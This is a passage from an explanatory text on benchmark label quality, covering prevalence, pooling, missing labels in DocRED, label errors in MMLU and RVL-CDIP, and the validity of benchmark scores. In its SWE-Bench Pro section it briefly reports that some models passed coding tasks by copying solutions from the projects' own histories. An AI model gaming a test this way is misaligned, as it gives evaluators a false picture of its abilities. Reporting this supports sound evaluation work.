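Prevalence also affects the probabilities that the threshold relies on. Elkan proved how to correct them, provided that the threats and the harmless comments are each of the same kind as before and only their proportions have changed. The easiest way is to use odds, meaning *p* / (1 − *p*):

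new odds = old odds × (odds of a threat in the new setting / odds of a threat in the old setting)

If a classifier trained on the 30% data rates a comment as 50% likely to be a threat, the comment's odds are 1. Multiplying those odds by the correction, (0.01/0.99) / (0.30/0.70), gives about 0.024, so in the live stream the comment has only about a 2.3% chance of being a threat. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so even a team that is very worried about missing threats should ignore it. Without this correction, the team would flag far too many comments.

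Keyword searches often make hate-speech datasets unrepresentative. Rahman and colleagues cite one such dataset in which 31% of the tweets are hateful, compared with under 3% of posts on Twitter as a whole. One user wrote 96% of the dataset's racist tweets.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well publicly available models detect hate speech in realistic data and in existing academic datasets. The realistic data were random samples of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet, following detailed guidelines. On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The models were scored by average precision, a measure of precision across different levels of recall. They averaged 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

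Lower prevalence is only part of the explanation. The models also confused hate speech with merely offensive tweets, which made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best model for each sample rated most hateful. Hatred of political groups was more common in most of the samples than in the academic datasets. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better, but the comparison shows how much a score can depend on the way researchers chose the test items.

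The results also show that a system can suit one use and not another. Tonneau and colleagues concluded that the models made too many errors to remove posts automatically, partly because they would probably delete posts that argue against hate speech. The models could still help human moderators decide what to read, but to catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English meant 5.1 million a day. If they read only 1%, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries.

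### Pooling: finding rare cases without a keyword list

Random sampling gives a realistic prevalence but finds few examples of a rare class. Of the 20,000 tweets from Kenya, only 31 were hateful. If a system found 25 of them, its recall would be 81%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 64% to 91%. Finding 1,000 hateful tweets at a rate of 31 per 20,000 would mean labelling about 645,000 tweets.

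Rahman and colleagues borrowed a compromise called pooling from research on search engines. TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has used pooling for decades. Its assessors judge the top results from many different search systems instead of every document in a huge collection. The method works best when the systems differ, because one may find relevant documents that the others miss.

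For hate speech, the procedure had four steps:

1. The team trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing datasets, producing 25 classifiers.
2. Every classifier scored the tweets in a large random collection.
3. The team kept any tweet that at least one classifier scored above a chosen threshold.
4. They drew a random sample from this pool and gave it to crowd workers to label. They had found that labelling only the highest-scoring tweets produced less varied hate speech.

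Of the 4,999 tweets in the final set, 14.1% were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from a standard list of hateful terms, another 14.6 did not. The best earlier dataset in the comparison, which combined keyword searches with random sampling, had 10.4. Datasets built only from keyword searches scored zero, a figure that assumes their keywords match the list.

The tweets without listed words were harder for the classifiers. BERT, the best of the three tested, had an F1 score of 47.8 for hateful tweets with these words and 26.7 for those without. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 15 hateful tweets, but the other two classifiers also scored lower on tweets without the words.

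Pooled data don't have a natural prevalence either, so anyone estimating a system's precision in use still has to adjust for prevalence. Putting a realistic prevalence into the formula isn't enough if the harmless items are also unusual. BERT wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless tweets that contained listed words, but under 4% of those that didn't. A false-positive rate measured on a keyword-based dataset could therefore greatly overstate how often a system would wrongly flag ordinary tweets.

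Pooling can also miss any form of hate speech that all 25 classifiers overlook, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the earlier datasets. As an alternative, they tested active learning, where a classifier repeatedly picks tweets for people to label and learns from their answers. It found about 80% of the hateful tweets after people had labelled half the data. But the test used only tweets that pooling had already selected, so it couldn't show whether active learning would find what pooling had missed.

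A team can look for these gaps by labelling a small random sample of the tweets outside the pool. The team should note in the provenance record how it selected each item, so that others can analyse the random sample separately.

### When annotators only check what a tool proposes

Missing positives are a greater problem when a benchmark treats as negative everything its tools didn't propose. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 true facts. A tool proposes some of them, annotators confirm 600, and nobody labels the other 400. A new system returns 800 facts. All are correct, but only 500 are among the 600 with labels, so the benchmark counts the other 300 as errors.

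| | Measured with the labels | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 500 / 800 = 62.5% | 800 / 800 = 100% |
| Recall | 500 / 600 = 83% | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |

Measured precision is far too low because the benchmark counts 300 correct facts as false positives. Measured recall is close to true recall only because the system found the unlabelled facts almost as often (300 of 400, or 75%) as the labelled ones. If it had found only 100 of the 400, measured recall would still be 83%, but true recall would be 60%.

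Measured recall can be trusted only if the system is about as likely to find an unlabelled positive as a labelled one. This is doubtful when the system resembles the tool that made the proposals, because both tend to find the same easy cases.

*DocRED* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2019) is a well-studied example. It is a benchmark for relation extraction, the task of finding facts that link the people, places and other entities in a text, such as who produced a song. It uses 5,053 Wikipedia passages and 96 types of relation. A passage mentions about 19.5 entities on average, which gives more than 350 pairs to check. The team considered it infeasible for annotators to label all of these from scratch, so for each passage it gave them an average of 19.9 proposals from Wikidata and 7.8 from relation-extraction models. The annotators' task was to delete the wrong proposals and add any missing relations.

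In 96 of the DocRED passages, the original annotators kept 1,167 of the proposed relations and added only 47. More than 70% of these additions concerned something that first appeared in the opening three sentences. For *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) had two experts relabel the same passages from scratch, which took about half an hour per passage. Together with the existing labels, this gave 3,308 relations, compared with 1,214 in DocRED. Huang and colleagues argue that the task discouraged additions, because annotators could find every relation only by checking every pair of entities, which was the work the proposals were supposed to save.

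The missing labels greatly distorted the scores of systems trained on DocRED. The table shows one of them, DocuNet, on the same 96 passages.

| | Original labels | Labels from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 66.9% | 89.1% |
| Recall | 59.9% | 29.3% |
| F1 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

We can work out from these figures that DocuNet returned about 1,090 relations. Roughly 730 were in the original labels, and another 240 were correct but unlabelled. It found 60% of the labelled relations but only about 12% of the missing ones, so its measured recall was twice the true value. One likely reason is that its training data had the same gaps, so training penalised it for proposing true relations that the annotators had missed.

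These gaps matter because one of the main uses of relation extraction is adding new facts to databases such as Wikidata. Most of the relations that the annotators kept came from Wikidata, so DocRED is best at measuring whether a system can find facts that Wikidata already contains.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting DocRED*, made a more complete version of 4,053 of the passages, called Re-DocRED. They used three newer models to propose more relations. Two people checked each proposal, and a third settled disagreements. The team also added relations that followed logically from others (if A is B's sibling, B is also A's sibling). They checked the test passages twice, and the average number of relations in each rose from 12.3 to 34.7, which suggests that about 65% had been missing.

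When Tan and colleagues trained and tested systems on the new version instead of the old one, F1 scores rose by 12.6 to 14.4 points. Three of the four systems had helped to propose the new labels, which could have given them an advantage. But the fourth, JEREX, had not, and its score rose about as much, from 59.0 to 72.6. The team also compared models trained on the original and new labels, testing both on the new labels. Recall was 32.1% with the original training labels and 69.4% with the new ones, while precision fell by only about 2 points.

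Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Re-DocRED still relies on proposals from models and may still lack some relations. In the second round of checking, annotators accepted only 43% of the proposals, down from 79% in the first, but the accepted ones still added six relations per passage. Huang and colleagues' slower method found about 34.5 relations per passage, similar to the average in Re-DocRED. That is some reassurance, but the two sets of labels may still contain different relations.

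Researchers still use both versions. *Relation as a Prior* (2025), for example, tests language models on each. A reader comparing scores from different papers has to check which labels they used. On the original version, a system can lose precision by finding true facts that nobody had listed.

A team can estimate how many positives are missing without relabelling everything. In the invented example with 600 labelled facts, suppose the tool did not propose 10,000 possible facts. The team labels a random 500 of these from scratch and finds 20 are true. This 4% rate suggests about 400 missing facts in total, with a plausible range of roughly 230 to 570.

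The team could instead have people check the 300 unlabelled facts that the new system returned. This would correct its precision, but recall would still be uncertain, because nobody would have looked for facts that both the tool and the system had missed.

### Designing the labelling around its purpose

Labelling in stages can work well if each stage is designed for the errors that matter most there. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes a dataset of 328,000 photographs in which crowd workers outlined 2.5 million everyday objects. Workers first recorded which types of object each photograph contained. Other workers then marked and outlined the individual objects, and could report that a type was absent. A false alarm in the first stage was therefore easy to correct, but if everyone in that stage missed the only dog in a photograph, nobody would look for it later.

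For this reason, eight workers labelled each photograph in the first stage, and a type of object counted as present if even one of them found it. If each worker has a 50% chance of noticing an object, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. This assumes that the workers miss objects independently, which is less likely when an object is half hidden behind a chair.

Lin and colleagues compared the workers with seven experts, all co-authors, using the experts' majority vote as the standard. The combined answers of eight workers had higher recall than any single expert. If anything, the standard should have favoured the experts, because each of them had helped to set it. But the comparison was between a group and individuals, so it doesn't show that a crowd worker notices more than an expert does, and several experts together might have done better still.

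Accepting a label whenever any one of eight workers reports it would be a poor way to produce final labels. If each worker wrongly reports a dog in 2% of the photographs without one, independently of the others, about 15% of those photographs will get at least one false report. COCO could use this rule because its later stages removed the mistakes. Similarly, a team testing software that removes names from medical records could have several people mark names, combine everything they marked, and have someone check the result. This would produce a more complete list of names without counting ordinary words as names.

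### Benchmarks without a single use

Many benchmarks are meant for general use, so their makers can't know how serious an error will be. Yao and colleagues wanted DocRED to be general-purpose because earlier datasets were too small, had unreliable labels, or suited only one subject or method. Organisers may also want to steer a field. *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation* describes how the planners of a US government-backed competition in the 1990s added a task on finding names, because it would be useful in many subjects and systems could soon do it accurately. It would have made little sense to choose one weighting of false positives against missed names for every possible use of such software.

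If one system finds more threats than another and also raises fewer false alarms, it is better for every use, whichever kind of error matters more. But if each system is better in one respect, as with Systems A and B above, ranking them by any single score favours one kind of use. Even in a general-purpose benchmark, ranking systems by F1 means weighing their errors in a particular way.

A benchmark's makers can leave the choice of threshold to readers by publishing the gold labels and each system's probability for every item. A developer can then apply any threshold and add up the costs of the errors. The makers can also publish an ROC plot, which shows a system's recall and false-positive rate at every threshold. *Cost Curves* (2006) recommends keeping this detail and quotes a warning about averages over all possible costs. Such an average is worthless if the lines for two systems cross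 and a developer knows which side of the crossing applies.

Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that covers only plausible thresholds. The standard score is the average squared difference between a system's probabilities and the correct labels, which are 1 for a threat and 0 otherwise. This is equivalent to averaging the loss from errors over every threshold from 0 to 1, including many that no real user would choose. If the makers of a threat benchmark believe that a miss is 5 to 30 times as bad as a false alarm, they would instead average over thresholds from about 0.03 to 0.17. They have to say which uses they have in mind, even if they can't agree on an exact ratio.

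But changing the metric can't make the labels suitable for every use. Tan and colleagues showed that incomplete labels can be almost as good as full ones for one task and seriously misleading for another. In a set of sentences labelled for relations, they changed 30% of the positive labels to "no relation" throughout the training and test data. For a model that only had to name the relation between two things already known to be related, the F1 score fell from 96.8 to 96.5. For a model that also had to work out which pairs were related, it fell from 90.9 to 68.5.

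Anyone who reuses a dataset for a new purpose therefore has to reconsider the labels as well as the metric. The invented dataset of video comments was made to test software that sends possible threats to a moderator. Suppose another developer wants to use it to test automatic bans. "Somebody should pay this guy a visit" is worth sending to a moderator, but one ambiguous sentence may not justify a ban. The developer should have people relabel the comments under the platform's rules on bans, and label a random sample of the platform's own comments to find out how common real violations are.

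Keeping only the comments on which all three annotators agreed would make a banning system's precision look better than it is, because it would leave out the ambiguous comments, where the system is most likely to punish someone unfairly.

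## What a provenance record lets a reader conclude from a benchmark score

A system that scores 92% on a benchmark gave the same answer as the gold label on 92% of the items. Its true accuracy could be higher or lower, depending on how many gold labels are wrong and whether the system makes the same mistakes.

### What wrong labels do to a score

The label error rate is the share of gold labels that are wrong by the benchmark's own definition. Call it *e*, and let *a* be a system's true accuracy on a task with two possible labels. The system's answer can match the gold label in two ways:

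- Both are right. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, this happens on *a*(1 − *e*) of the items.
- Both are wrong. With only two labels, two wrong answers must be the same answer, so they match. This happens on (1 − *a*)*e* of the items.

Adding the two gives:

observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 6% of the gold labels are wrong, a system with a true accuracy of 98% scores 92.2%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 89.6%.

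The better system still comes out ahead, but its lead shrinks from 3 points to about 2.6. The formula is equivalent to *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), so label errors multiply every difference by 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.88 here. A developer who tests both systems on the same items needs about 30% more of them to detect the smaller difference (1 / 0.88² = 1.29). A reader who knows *e* can also work backwards from a score:

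true accuracy = (observed accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

A low rate of labelling errors can still badly distort a benchmark score when the class of interest is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments are threats, and 1% of the labels in each class are wrong. One threat is then labelled "no threat" and 99 harmless comments are labelled "threat", so half of the 198 comments labelled as threats are harmless. Measured against these labels, a system that classified every comment correctly would score 99% on accuracy and precision but only 50% on recall. A benchmark's makers should therefore report the error rate for each class as well as the overall rate.

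### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

The formula no longer holds if a system has learned the annotators' mistakes, perhaps from training data that the same people labelled. Here are invented results for 1,000 items, 60 of which have wrong gold labels:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct on the 940 items with right labels | 920 | 920 |
| Truly correct on the 60 items with wrong labels | 60 | 10 |
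| Wrong gold labels reproduced | 0 | 50 |
| True accuracy | 98% | 93% |
| Benchmark score | 92% | 97% |

System A gets no credit for its 60 correct answers on the mislabelled items, while System B gets credit for 50 wrong ones. System B therefore leads by 5 points, even though it is the worse system.

System B's score is suspicious because a system that was always right would score only 94%. Any system that scores above 1 − *e* must be reproducing some of the wrong labels. A system that scores lower may be reproducing some too.

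The label error rate limits how far wrong labels can distort a comparison between two systems. At worst, the system that was right on an item is marked wrong and the system that was wrong is marked right, which changes the difference between them by two items. So if a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong and two scores differ by more than 2*e*, label errors can't have reversed their order on those items. With an error rate of 6%, the scores would have to be more than 12 percentage points apart, which is much more than usually separates the leading systems.

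Something close to the invented case happened with RVL-CDIP, a benchmark in which systems sort scanned pages from lawsuits against US tobacco companies into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a check of all 400,000 pages that changed the category of 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages. A classifier that put all 1,166 in their corrected categories could score at most 97.1% under the original labels, but the best published score is 98.8%.

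LayoutLMv3, a model that reads both the text and the image of a page, was trained on the original labels. It gave the old label to 75.8% of the 1,166 pages and the corrected label to 15.7%. The table compares its accuracy with a much simpler classifier's, which uses weighted word counts and ready-made image features.

| | Original labels | Corrected test labels | Corrected training and test labels |
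|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Simpler classifier | 93.1% | 94.8% | 97.1% |

For the two right-hand columns, Larson and Leach also removed 3,553 test pages that fitted no category, fitted several or remained uncertain. When they corrected the test labels, the simpler classifier moved ahead by only 0.2 points, and its figures come from one training run, while LayoutLMv3's are averages of three. LayoutLMv3 regained the lead after it was trained on corrected labels. Someone choosing between the two existing classifiers needs the middle column, while someone planning to train a new one on clean data needs the last.

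Other corrections have hardly changed the order of systems. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports one such case, for 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But on just the photographs whose labels were corrected, which made up 2.9% of the test set, the classifier that had ranked first under the old labels fell to 29th, and the one that had ranked last rose to first. By the paper's calculation, two well-known classifiers would have changed places in the overall ranking if that share had been about 9%.

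A more recent example is *From Small to Large* (2026), which tested 12 language models on medical questions. An auditing model rejected 125 of the questions. Removing them raised every score by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two models that had tied. The 12 models apparently differed little in how often they reproduced the faulty answers.

### What auditors found, and what they knew about the labels

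Northcutt and colleagues examined ten test sets of images, text and audio. They trained a model for each and flagged items where its predictions conflicted strongly with the label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the original label. The workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels on average, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets.

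This definition of an error includes items on which the workers couldn't agree. In IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, the audit found 725 errors. A majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of these, and the other 552 had no majority. IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. The five workers' opinions count if the benchmark is meant to test how a review reads to other people, but not if it is meant to test whether a system can predict the reviewer's rating. An auditor therefore has to know how and why the labels were made to decide which ones are errors.

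The result also depended on who checked the labels and how long they took. The crowd workers spent about 5 seconds on each image and found errors in about 6% of ImageNet. Experts later spent 67 seconds per image on a sample that included photographs the model had not flagged, and found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true figure was closer to 20%. In more than half of the problem cases the model had missed, the original label and another label were both correct, so the figure partly depends on whether a photograph of two objects with one label counts as an error.

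#### MMLU

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, and some of the official answers are wrong. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives the example of a question about which biotic, or living, factor could affect a population's growth. The official answer is the destruction of the ozone layer, but the correct answer is a sudden fall in the number of animals available as food.

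Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts review 100 questions from each subject. They checked whether each question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option was the official answer. Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions had a fault. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions did.

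The reviewers looked for the original source of each question, but they describe MMLU's annotation procedure as under-documented and could not explain many of the errors. Several faults correspond to details that a provenance record would contain:

- Some chemistry questions had lost text when someone copied them. Part of the question had become option A, and option D was missing. A link to the source would have made this easy to check.
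- Law questions assumed US law without saying so.
- Some machine-learning questions relied on knowledge that had gone out of date.
- One question asked about perceptions of corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013. One published source supported the official answer and another contradicted it.

Gema and colleagues report large changes in ranking after they removed faulty questions from the worst-affected subjects. In virology, for example, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th to first. That rise is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 43 virology questions remained and first and fifth place were one question apart. The new ranking also covered just ten models, far fewer than the old one.

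Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used newer models to look for wrong answers in MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their preprint of 1 December. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out the 69 on which all the models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one. The official answer was wrong for 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The earlier expert review had already caught 34 of the 63.

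One of these questions asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The official answer was that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That is the standard textbook answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Agreement among models doesn't prove an official answer wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that when two models were both wrong, they tended to give the same wrong answer. Yue and Vance therefore needed people to judge the disputes. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 resolved cases. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose a different option.

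Unanimous disagreement is a good sign that an answer is wrong, but it misses most wrong answers. The 5,406 questions included 85 wrong answers that the earlier review had corrected, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. Adding the 29 new errors gives at least 114 wrong answers, or 2.1% of the questions. Gema and colleagues' estimate of 6.49% is higher partly because it also counts unclear questions.

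#### SWE-Bench Pro

Auditors of SWE-Bench Pro knew where its material came from, and those origins explain many of the benchmark's faults. The benchmark takes programming tasks from the history of real software projects. A model must change the software, for example by adding a feature, and its solution must pass a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, but OpenAI withdrew the recommendation that July after an audit.

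*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's check of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4% of all 731) to be broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Neither review examined the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the total could be higher.

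Some tests rejected working solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others were so incomplete that a partial solution could pass. According to OpenAI, the first group was too strict because developers had written those tests to check one particular change to their own software, often after long discussions with colleagues, and not to judge every possible solution.

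The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Passing a task with incomplete tests may not mean that the model solved it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

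### Can an audit replace a provenance record?

There is a good case for spending effort on audits instead of documentation. A provenance record contains only what the dataset's makers chose to write, while an auditor checks the labels themselves. A description of the students who collected MMLU's questions would not reveal that its answer to the question about the ozone layer was wrong. Audits are also becoming less work, since models can read every question and people need to check only the doubtful ones.

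Faults in a benchmark can change a model's score substantially. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed the questions, official answers and grading of six benchmarks. After they corrected or removed faulty questions, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Some faults have nothing to do with labels. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, gives the example of a grading program that rejects "4.00" because the official answer is "4". An auditor can catch this by reading the model's answers, but the provenance record for the labels can't show it.

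An auditor needs a definition to judge the labels against. RVL-CDIP's original makers published no definitions of the 16 categories. Nobody documented who assigned the labels, though the available evidence suggests it was staff at the library that hosted the documents. Larson and Leach therefore had to write their own definitions, based on what each category contained.

Larson and Leach's definitions directly affected the number of errors they counted. The original labels put some scanned cheques under "budget" and others under "invoice". Larson and Leach decided that all cheques belonged under "budget" because cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages in an initial sample and 3.8% of the invoices. Each category has 25,000 pages, so the decision probably turned about 950 invoice labels into errors. The opposite rule would have created about 2,200 errors under "budget". The overall error rate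 of 10.5% therefore measures how far the labels depart from Larson and Leach's definitions. The librarians may have correctly followed a different rule.

An automated audit is least useful when a missing definition has caused consistent errors. A method like Northcutt and colleagues' needs a model trained on mostly correct labels. If annotators regularly put memos under "letter", the model learns to do the same, and the audit doesn't flag the errors. In RVL-CDIP, 31% of the "letter" labels were wrong by Larson and Leach's definitions, and most of the pages moved to another category were memos. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking the whole collection, and the project's leader reviewed every label that they rejected or were unsure about.

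Missing definitions can mislead other researchers too. The RVL-CDIP benchmark includes receipts under "budget" and business cards under "resume", but Larson and Leach describe teams that used both as examples of documents that belong to none of its categories.

Automatic flags also need human judgement. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) searched 31,312 groups of repeated exam questions for conflicting official answers and flagged 27. Only two were real conflicts. In 14, the questions came with different pictures, which the text file did not include. Nine were differences in spacing or punctuation, and the other two had harmless explanations.

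#### Whose judgement, and what nobody labelled

Auditors' labels raise the same questions about background and procedure as annotators' labels. Suppose five people in Australia audit the invented collection of video comments and reject 6% of the labels. They might be correcting mistakes, or they might understand some phrases differently from the British annotators. Lee and colleagues found differences between countries, so an audit by people from one country can replace one local standard with another. The audited benchmark would look cleaner, but a reader would still need to know whose judgement its labels reflect.

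If a benchmark's creators release each annotator's answer, auditors can identify disputed labels without collecting new ones. VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, includes ten people's answers to every question. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checked the benchmark's official answers against them. For 13% of the questions, at most three of the ten people had given the official answer. Among the questions that every model failed, the share was 53%. One official answer, "photoshop", had come from only one person. Without the individual answers, the disputed questions that every model failed would look like the hardest in the benchmark.

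Disagreement can also vary widely within a benchmark. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three benchmarks that test how well a model's ratings match people's. Agreement between people was low on 3% to 50% of the items, depending on the benchmark and the quality they were rating. A reader can't tell from a model's overall score how well it does on the items where people broadly agree.

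An auditor who checks only existing labels also can't find what nobody collected or labelled, such as the relations missing from DocRED or threats that don't contain a team's search terms. The auditor would know to look for these only from a record of how the team chose and labelled its texts.

The choice of items to audit matters for a similar reason. If auditors examine only the questions a model was marked wrong on, every correction raises its score, and they never see the questions where a wrong answer matched a wrong official answer. *From Small to Large* partly guarded against this by adding 60 questions that all 12 models had solved, without telling the auditing model which ones they were.

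#### A full record can describe wrong labels

Good documentation doesn't make labels correct. About 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, even though they came from known projects, with known changes and tests. The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam and the outdated rheumatic fever answer in AusClinBench also had documented origins.

The record makes an audit easier to carry out and interpret. The guidelines let an auditor distinguish a label that breaks the rules from one that follows a rule the auditor dislikes. The annotators' codes let the auditor check whether one person made most of the mistakes. The auditor still has to look at the labels, preferably starting with a random sample to estimate the error rate for the whole benchmark.

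### What a validity argument needs

A benchmark could have no wrong labels and still fail to measure what people say it measures. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about a wider ability or property. Label validity is one part of construct validity. If a benchmark of threats contains only comments with the word "kill", every label could be correct, but a good score would not show that a system can recognise threats in general.

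*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each paper claimed to measure, which task and metric it used, and what it concluded. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement of 0.52). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a major conference.

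Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which together describe what a convincing validity argument needs. For the invented benchmark of threats, they would mean the following:

1. **Define what the benchmark measures.** The team has to say what counts as a threat and what it has left out, such as threats in images. The guidelines and the intended use provide most of this.
2. **Measure that and as little else as possible.** If a system has to give its answer in an unusual format, it might recognise the threat and still fail. The team can test this by allowing other formats.
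3. **Choose representative items.** The record should show how the team chose the comments, and from which places and dates. Of the benchmarks in the review, 12% used only whatever data was easy to obtain.
4. **Explain the limits of reused data.** If the comments came from an older dataset, its original purpose and labelling procedure still matter.
5. **Prepare for contamination.** Dated comments and labels help with this, as does a private set of items.
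6. **Use statistics to compare systems.** With 1,000 items, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way from the choice of items alone. Where labels depend on personal judgement, the team should also describe the annotators and report how much they varied.
7. **Analyse the errors.** If a system misses threats mainly in long comments, the benchmark may be measuring its ability to handle long texts.
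8. **Justify the claim.** The team should explain why success on this task is evidence of success in real use, and compare the results with those of similar benchmarks or a more realistic trial.

A provenance record supports most of these steps but can't complete the argument. For example, it can show that moderators labelled the comments, but only a trial with moderators can show whether a system with a higher score will help them find more threats.

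Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its makers describe it as a way to study informal reasoning and say the problems require both reading comprehension and logic. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating the scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Models also did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals.

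### What a score supports when part of the record is missing

Suppose a system finds 90% of the threats in the invented collection of video comments. The table shows what a reader could conclude with the full record, with one answer missing, and with no record. The last column gives a possible way to recover some of the missing support for a conclusion.

| Missing from the record | What the 90% still supports | What it no longer supports | What would help |
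|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The system finds about 90% of the comments that this kind of panel, following these guidelines, would label as threats in UK news-video comments from March to August 2025 | (Even a full record can't show that the labels are correct or that the system will do as well elsewhere) | Audit a random sample against the guidelines, then run a trial in real use |
| Who labelled | The system finds 90% of what some unidentified annotators called threats | That it agrees with experienced moderators, or with any other particular group | Ask several moderators to label a random sample without seeing the gold labels |
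| Where the texts and annotators came from | The system meets the standard of this panel on these comments | That it understands threats as people in a given country or community would | Collect local comments and have local people label them |
| When people wrote and labelled the texts | The system did well on a fixed collection of unknown age | That it can handle current language or rules, or that it had not seen the answers in training | Test it on comments written after its training ended, with newly dated labels |
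| Why the team collected the labels | The system has a recall of 90% under the definition in the guidelines | That it is suitable for a particular decision, such as banning an account | Decide how harmful each kind of error is, then relabel a random sample from the platform where the system will work |
| How the team chose texts and produced the gold labels | The system matches 90% of the final "threat" labels | That the labels are reliable, that annotators worked independently, or that the system finds 90% of all threats, including unlabelled ones | Obtain the individual labels, have new annotators label a sample independently, and search the unlabelled texts for missed threats |
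| All five answers | The system's output matches 90% of the "threat" labels in a file | Any claim about how well it recognises threats | Treat the texts as unlabelled, or choose another benchmark |
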